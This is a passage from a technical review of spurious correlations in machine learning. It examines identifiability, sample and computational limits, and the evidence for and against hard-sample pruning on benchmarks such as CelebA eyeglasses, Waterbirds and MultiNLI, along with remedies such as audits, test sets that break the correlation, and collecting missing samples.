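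More information does not always help. In classifying land cover from satellite data, the method was 66.1% accurate on a new continent when it used location, but 62.5% when it used climate. Climate affects what grows in a place, so it directly helps predict the label, which violates the first requirement.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses similar information to decide which samples are worth labelling. It treats a photograph's region or camera as a noisy guide to its environment. Bird photographs from Spain and Portugal may show nearly the same mix of birds and backgrounds, while those from Iceland may differ. The method selects photographs for labelling from the sources where the model is most uncertain on average. The usual approach of selecting the most uncertain individual photographs can fail because a model that relies on backgrounds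 confidently misclassifies a waterbird on land, so that photograph is never selected.

### How different the environments must be

Besides proving that no amount of data is enough when the cue behaves the same way in every environment, Zhou and colleagues calculate how many samples are needed when its behaviour varies. The critical number of samples per environment is

n = constant × k(d − k) / (E × γ²)

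where d is the number of dimensions in the input, k is the number that belong to the core feature, E is the number of environments, and γ measures how much the cue's behaviour differs between them. Halving the difference quadruples the number of samples. If 1,000 samples per environment are enough at γ = 0.4, it takes 4,000 at 0.2 and 16,000 at 0.1. A few very different environments can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

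The formula holds only if the features are normally distributed, the label is a linear function of the core feature plus noise, and the environments differ in every spurious direction. The last condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments, where d is the total number of dimensions and k is the number of core dimensions. With 20 dimensions, four of them core, at least 17 environments are needed.

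Zhou and colleagues' simulations normally use those dimensions but only four environments, so they illustrate the trend without testing the formula. When γ rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of core features that their method picked correctly rose from 20%, the rate expected from random guessing, to 100%.

The results on real benchmarks are harder to interpret. On coloured digits, worst-group accuracy with invariant risk minimisation rose from 61% to 84% when the environments became more diverse. But standard training, which ignores environments, improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%. Most of the gain must have come from something other than comparing environments, probably a less misleading training set.

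### Possible in principle but too slow

Even with enough data from different environments, finding the core features may take too much computation. The obvious method is to check every set of features for one that predicts the label equally well in every environment. There are 4,845 ways to choose four core features out of 20, but about 2 × 10⁴² ways to choose 40 out of 200, which is too many for any computer to check.

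Zhou and colleagues prove that in some cases this exhaustive search would succeed with a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can. The proof assumes that it is hard to find a hidden pattern involving only a few of many measurements. They acknowledge that this assumption doesn't follow from the standard ones in the field.

The result is also less about spurious features than it first appears. In the constructed cases, the difficulty lies in finding the core pattern among the other measurements, and it would remain if there were no cue at all. The cue would be easy to find and drop, because it is a single separate measurement whose link to the label visibly changes between environments.

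Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) give better evidence for a computational barrier in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of measurements gives the same useful linear prediction of the label in two environments, even when the data are sufficient to determine the core features. So no algorithm can decide this quickly in every case unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists assume that this is false.

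Both results concern the worst case. Gu and colleagues also describe a method that is fast when the measurements have a simple enough structure. Their example of telling cows from camels by body shape, background colour and temperature has only seven sets of measurements to check. If the background matches the animal 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, a researcher can see at once that its link to the label is unstable.

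The barrier matters most when nobody has a short list of suspected features and an algorithm must search thousands of pixels or internal units. Zhou and colleagues count Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits among the easier cases because a few cues in them change a lot. For such data, they suggest simply calculating each feature's correlation with the label in each environment and looking for large differences.

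### Eyeglasses on some men

The eyeglasses data fill three of the four cells:

| | Without eyeglasses | With eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Labelled "woman" | No samples |
| Men | Labelled "man" | Labelled "man" |

The correlation is imperfect because some men in the training data don't wear glasses. A rule based only on glasses gets all of these men wrong, while a rule based only on faces can get everyone right. But the training data has no women with glasses, so answering "man" whenever the face looks male or the person wears glasses also fits. This rule disagrees with the rule based on faces only about women with glasses, the group on which Mulchandani and Kim's model fails.

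In the experiment with text features, the researchers also trained classifiers on three cells, with labels that followed the weaker feature, and tested them on the fourth. Across the 663 pairs, the classifiers got the fourth cell right in 69% of cases. They failed systematically when the other feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 on the log-odds scale, or odds of over 300,000 to 1. Three cells are often enough in practice, but the outcome depends on the model's inductive bias because the data fit both rules.

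Strictly speaking, Lin and colleagues' argument applies here too. The data could have come from a process in which glasses partly determine the label and faces match it perfectly. Mulchandani and Kim's assumption that every sample contains its core feature rules this out, since at least half of the men don't wear glasses. The assumption is reasonable for this task, but it would not identify the core feature if another feature also matched every label. If all the photographs of men came from one website and had its watermark, the watermark and the face would match the labels equally well, just as Spanish and code did.

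A second dataset from another environment would help only if it included people whom the rule combining faces and glasses would misclassify. If a researcher compared the 10% and 50% versions, with equal numbers of men and women in each, men would make up 47% of people without glasses in the first and 33% in the second. Glasses alone are therefore an unstable guide to the label. But the combined rule is right about everyone in both versions, so the comparison gives no reason to reject it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their appendix. When the core feature predicts the label perfectly, comparing environments can't show that an added cue is spurious.

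The computational barriers do not matter when there are only two features to compare. The eyeglasses data lack correctly labelled photographs of women with glasses, which would directly rule out the combined rule. In the text experiments, the effect of such counterexamples depended on their number, not their share of the training set, so a larger dataset should not need proportionally more of them.

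## Does removing hard samples work when the spurious feature is unknown?

Mulchandani and Kim propose hard-sample pruning, which may remove the samples that do most of the harm even when no one can tell which samples carry a cue, provided that the harmful samples are hard. They train a network for a few epochs, score how hard each sample is, delete the same share of the hardest samples from each class, and train a new network on the rest.

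The method assumes that, in an unidentifiable setting, samples carrying the cue are spread evenly across difficulty, so the hardest tenth of a class contains about a tenth of its carriers. It also assumes that the network learns most of its reliance on the cue from the hard carriers, as the experiments with planted cues and deleted carriers suggest. If both hold, deleting the hardest samples should remove the harmful carriers, along with many harmless samples.

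In the 50% version of the eyeglasses data, deleting the hardest 10% of each class would remove 500 women and 500 men, including about 250 men with glasses. Half of the remaining 4,500 men would still wear glasses. Such pruning doesn't change the share of the class with the misleading cue, so it can work only if hard samples with the cue matter much more than easy ones.

An even spread doesn't guarantee that the deleted samples include the harmful carriers. If the network has already begun to use the glasses when it scores the photographs, some men with the hardest faces may have become easy to fit and would escape deletion. The quartile shares could still look even, because there may be few harmful carriers.

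### Results on CelebA and Hard ImageNet

Mulchandani and Kim report that pruning a small share of the hardest samples in CelebA gave high accuracy on women with glasses. They tried shares from 10% to 97%, but give the accuracies only in charts. In NC State's press release, Kim says the deletions solve the problem without "significant adverse effects".

Removing the glasses cue might not explain all of the improvement. The hardest men are probably those whose faces the network is least able to distinguish from women's. Deleting them could make the network more likely to classify any face as a woman's, which would raise accuracy on women with glasses even if the network still associated glasses with men. Deleting the hardest women should have the opposite effect, but the two effects may not cancel out. A good control would be to delete only hard men without glasses and see whether accuracy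 on women with glasses still rises.

On Hard ImageNet, Mulchandani and Kim deleted 4% to 20% of each class, and the network then mislabelled fewer dog sleds as skis. The training set has 100 ski pictures, so they deleted only 4 to 20 of them. The standard validation set has 50 dog sleds, so if they tested on it, each picture accounts for two percentage points. The error rates in their chart range from roughly 15% to 35%, which would be a difference of about ten pictures. This is encouraging for a method that uses no information about the snow, but the samples are very small, so the experiment needs repeating with more pictures.

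### What the method needs when the cue is strong

In their conference slides, Mulchandani and Kim recommend deleting the hardest samples when the setting is unidentifiable. When it is identifiable, they recommend deleting only the hardest samples that carry the cue, which requires group labels.

They tested the second rule on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. The table compares it with other methods, using the figures in their paper. Average accuracy is in brackets.

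| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.81% (98.10%) | 65.9% (82.8%) |
| Just Train Twice | Validation only | 86.7% (93.3%) | 72.6% (78.6%) |
| Group-robust training | Training and validation | 86.0% (93.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| Last layer retrained on balanced training data | Training and validation | 90.2% (97.0%) | 71.5% (82.5%) |
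| Pruning hard carriers | Training and validation | 90.93% (92.48%) | 75.88% (81.07%) |

Sagawa and colleagues' group-robust training concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It does better than pruning on MultiNLI, so the claim of state-of-the-art results on these benchmarks is wrong for that dataset. On Waterbirds, pruning's lead over last-layer retraining is smaller than the variation between runs. Mulchandani and Kim also leave out a version of last-layer retraining that uses separate, balanced data. Fazla and Hashemi list that version at 92.1%.

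It is also unclear how much of the Waterbirds result comes from deleting hard samples that carry the cue, because the method also makes the two classes equal in size. Suppose it deletes the harder half of the waterbirds on water, leaving 528, and then deletes landbirds on land until the classes match. Each class would have 584 birds, and the share of landbirds on water would rise from 5% to 32%. That change alone should weaken the cue considerably. Fazla and Hashemi reached 92.67% with a random subset balanced by group, without using difficulty.

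### Evidence for keeping hard samples

Dharmasiri and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice in a much larger study. They tested five difficulty and similarity scores on ten datasets with known cues, and trained models on the hardest, easiest or randomly chosen samples. For people without group labels, they suggest prioritizing the hardest samples, as long as the subset isn't too small.

These are their worst-group accuracies on three datasets, using the same early-error score as Mulchandani and Kim. Keeping the easiest 40% of samples means deleting the hardest 60%.

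| Samples kept | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 40% | 58.2% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| Hardest 40% | 74.6% | 38.3% | 46.0% |
| Easiest 40% | 30.2% | 79.0% | 46.0% |
| Random 60% | 67.3% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Hardest 60% | 73.2% | 61.1% | 65.3% |
| Easiest 60% | 26.5% | 71.7% | 54.5% |

On Waterbirds, deleting the hard samples severely harms the model, while keeping them helps. A strong cue makes samples easy when it agrees with the label, so the hard samples include most of those that break the correlation. The training set has 1,113 waterbirds, of which 56 are on land. If all 56 were among the hardest fifth of the class, deleting that fifth would leave 890 waterbirds, all on water, and the network would no longer need features of the bird itself to classify them.

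When 40% of the data was kept, keeping the hardest samples did better than a random choice on six of the ten datasets, the same on one and worse on three. Keeping the easiest samples did worse than a random choice on nine. The exception was CelebA hair colour, which at first seems to support deleting hard samples.

However, that result probably has little to do with hard carriers. Dharmasiri and colleagues take equal numbers from each class as far as they can. Forty percent of CelebA is about 65,000 photographs, so an equal split would need more than 32,000 photographs of blond people, but there are only about 24,000. All of these therefore stay in the training set, and the difficulty scores only decide which of the other photographs to keep. People who are hard to recognise as not blond probably tend to have light hair. A network trained on them would answer "blond" less often, and its accuracy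 would fall most for blond men. A network trained on people with obviously dark hair would answer "blond" more often.

The average accuracies, 94.9% with the hardest samples and 88.0% with the easiest, fit this explanation. We would expect this gap if the network trained on the easiest samples mislabels more of the people who aren't blond, who make up 85% of the dataset. The advantage of the easiest samples also disappears when the subset grows to 60% of the data. Results on this task seem noisy. Worst-group accuracy for a subset balanced by true group labels fell from 71.1% to 56.7% when the subset grew from 40% to 60% of the data.

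On MultiNLI, a model trained on only the hardest 40% of samples had trouble learning the task itself. Its average accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 78.8% for a random subset. With the hardest 60%, the model did better on the worst group than one trained on a random subset. Very small subsets of hard samples are even worse. On MetaShift, training on the hardest 10% gave 11.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 58.5% for a random 10%.

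None of this refutes Mulchandani and Kim's result, because all ten datasets are established benchmarks with known cues, and none has the low, one-sided coverage of the eyeglasses data. One experiment by Dharmasiri and colleagues even supports the idea behind pruning. They built small subsets of Waterbirds and of UrbanCars (with the object as the cue) with equally many samples from each group, and varied only the difficulty within the groups. Choosing the hardest samples gave similar or lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random. Hard samples can therefore do harm within a single group, even though they help when they break the correlation.

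### The closest thing to a replication

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the CelebA or Hard ImageNet pruning experiments, although Mulchandani and Kim have released their code. In the closest test, Fazla and Hashemi deleted 20% of each of four datasets in different ways. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Samples deleted (20%) | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
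|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.44% | 36.02% | 72.45% | 61.87% |
| Hardest by early error | 28.56% | 0.00% | 65.97% | 32.67% |
| Easiest by early error | 81.07% | 55.48% | 72.92% | 68.80% |
| Random, only where cue agrees with label | 81.52% | 48.29% | 72.45% | 70.27% |
| Easy cue and hard core feature | 83.71% | 62.09% | 74.54% | 73.87% |

The second row shows blind hard-sample pruning when the spurious cues are strong. On Waterbirds, it scores 51 points lower than random deletion, which confirms Mulchandani and Kim's warning about identifiable settings.

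The method in the last row uses the two-stage score to find samples with an easy cue and a hard core feature, without group labels. It is close to Mulchandani and Kim's second rule and gives the best result on all four datasets. The most informative comparison is with the method in the row above, which also deletes samples where the cue agrees with the label but ignores difficulty. Choosing the hard ones gains between 2 and 4 points on the three photograph datasets and 14 points on the coloured digits, but the results of random deletion on the digits had a standard deviation of 16 points. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods also identify the groups differently. It is moderate evidence that hard samples carrying the cue do more harm than easy ones, though only when the cue is strong.

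### Choosing without knowing the setting

Deleting hard samples may therefore help with a cue like the eyeglasses, but with a cue like the Waterbirds background it removes the samples most needed for training. The difficulty comparison can be used to distinguish the two cases, but it requires labels for the cue, and anyone with those labels could use a more reliable remedy.

One dataset can also contain both kinds of cue. Suppose most of the men in a set of photographs were outdoors, most of the women were indoors, and a tenth of the men wore glasses. The hardest photographs of men would include many taken indoors. Deleting the hardest photographs of men would weaken the link between men and glasses but strengthen the link between men and the outdoors.

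Kim suggests in the press release that people with an unexplained performance problem could use pruning to find out whether a spurious correlation is the cause. This would work only if they could already measure accuracy on the affected samples. Without a test set that includes women with glasses, they wouldn't see the improvement. If average accuracy rose instead, the reason could be that pruning had removed wrong labels. *Data Pruning* (2026) found that on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, deleting samples by the early-error score worked about as well as deleting the known wrong labels first.

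Mulchandani and Kim emphasise that their method needs no tuning, unlike earlier ones that fail without a validation set resembling the test conditions. But a user still has to choose how much to delete and when to score the samples. The shares Mulchandani and Kim tried deleting range from 4% on Hard ImageNet to 97% on CelebA. They also score samples at different epochs for different datasets, without explaining why. On Waterbirds, they use epoch 1, while Dharmasiri and colleagues use epoch 20 and Fazla and Hashemi use epoch 30.

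If the cue is unknown, the user has to pick a share and an epoch without being able to check the result. These choices may not matter much, since pruning worked over a wide range of shares on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but those experiments had group labels.

### What else gets deleted

Some hard samples are mislabelled or too blurred to be useful, but others are correctly labelled examples of something rare. Suppose 2% of the men have long hair and all of them are among the hardest 10%. Pruning that 10% would remove every long-haired man from the training set. Even if the network then misclassified all such men, accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of men and women would fall by at most one percentage point.

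Average accuracy is therefore a poor check for side effects. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) found a similar problem in standard tests on new kinds of data. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on the new data overall, but not within some coherent subsets of it. Deleting an equal share of each class, as Mulchandani and Kim do, prevents pruning from removing most of a hard class but doesn't protect a rare type of sample within a class.

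Pruning more samples can lower average accuracy substantially. When Fazla and Hashemi kept 40% of Waterbirds and removed samples with an easy cue and a hard core feature, average accuracy was 92.55%, compared with 97.97% when they removed samples at random from those where the cue agrees with the label. Removing the samples with an easy cue and a hard core feature raised worst-group accuracy by only about two points over random removal.

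Hard samples are also more valuable when data is plentiful. Paul and colleagues found that leaving out the hardest CIFAR-10 images helped when they deleted 60% of the dataset, but not when they deleted 50%. They concluded that with enough data, keeping such images does no harm and may help.

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) proves that in a simplified classification problem with far more samples (P) than input dimensions (N), the best strategy is to keep only the 2N hardest samples. The test error then shrinks in proportion to N/P instead of √(N/P). With 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples, N/P is 0.01 and √(N/P) is 0.1. The setting has no spurious cue, so the theorem doesn't contradict Mulchandani and Kim, but it does show that difficulty alone is not a reason to delete a sample.

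### Small labelled audits

Before deleting hard samples, a researcher can quickly compare the 100 hardest samples of each class with 100 random ones from the same class by eye. Among 100 random waterbirds, about five would be on land. If 30 of the 100 hardest were on land, deleting them would clearly be a mistake. The comparison might also reveal a cue that nobody had suspected, because the forests behind the hardest waterbirds would stand out.

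The check is less conclusive for a weak cue. If 10 of the 100 hardest men wore glasses, and so did 10 of the random ones, the true share among the hardest could still be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. A person comparing the two sets would also have no reason to notice the glasses. Finding no difference therefore makes a strong cue less likely, but doesn't show that pruning will help.

Once someone has named a cue, a few labels can be enough to estimate which images carry it. *SpurCon* (2026) describes labelling ten images in each group by hand and using them to estimate the cue in all the others. The estimate scored a random image with the cue higher than a random one without it 95.4% of the time on Waterbirds, 97.3% on a set of chest X-rays and 80.9% on a set of skin images. Rare groups take more work to label, since a person would have to look through about 200 randomly chosen waterbirds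 to find ten on land. In the eyeglasses data, they would find no women with glasses to label.

An automatic detector followed by a manual check is practical for glasses. *SAGE* (2026) reports an audit of 3,437 face photographs that a commercial service had labelled by type of eyewear. The researchers corrected 125 labels, or 3.64%. The service had sometimes confused reading glasses with sunglasses, and 39 of the faces had no glasses. It had mistaken face paint and the shadows of hat brims for sunglasses. The eyeglasses data has 5,000 men, so checking them all by hand would take a similar amount of work.

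### Test sets that break the correlation

An audit of the training data shows which cues are present, but finding out whether the model relies on them takes a test. An ordinary validation set can't serve as that test, because a random split of the data contains the same correlations as the training set. *SpurBreast* (2025) demonstrates this using breast MRI scans. Its training and validation sets link the diagnosis to an unrelated property of the images, but its test set doesn't. Models can score well in validation by using that property and then do much worse on the test set.

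Such tests are most useful when they cover many cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* collects 124 kinds of spurious correlation from questions about images that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. Each kind has one realistic example and ten synthetic ones. The best of 15 models got 35.0% right, and fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4%. The benchmark is deliberately hard because it was built from one model's errors, so the 35.0% figure doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

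Measured accuracy is also less certain when there are few test samples. If a model labels half of 100 women with glasses correctly, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and with 20 women it is about 22. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several remedies when data was scarce and the cue very strong, and found that validation sets contained too few samples from the rare groups to tune models or choose between them reliably.

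### Collecting the missing samples

The most direct remedy for the eyeglasses data is to add photographs of women with glasses. A few could have a large effect, because the model gets these samples wrong. In the logistic model from the 100-sample experiments, a man with glasses whose correct label gets a probability of 0.95 pushes the weight for glasses up by 0.05. A woman with glasses whose correct label gets a probability of 0.2 pushes it down by 0.8, as much as 16 such men push it up. This remedy works whether or not the difficulty scores reveal the men with glasses.

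Balancing the data by deletion is cheaper, but *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) notes that it often requires group labels and can lower ordinary accuracy on skewed datasets. The eyeglasses data has no women with glasses, so balancing it would mean deleting every man with glasses, which would leave the model with no examples of glasses. When Mulchandani and Kim trained a model without glasses in the training set, it still labelled most women with glasses correctly, so deletion would be reasonable if new photographs were unavailable.

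Another option is counterfactual knowledge distillation, which changes training images just enough to alter the model's prediction and adds the edited versions to the training set. It doesn't need group labels, so it is more suitable than most alternatives when nobody has recorded the cue. It was the most consistent method in Delzer and Bender's comparison, but Bender helped develop it, so an outside comparison would be valuable.

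Someone who can't identify the cue can still collect photographs from new sources and label a random sample of them. Choosing the photographs for which the model's predictions are least certain works less well because, as Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues point out, it misses those that the model misclassifies with high confidence.
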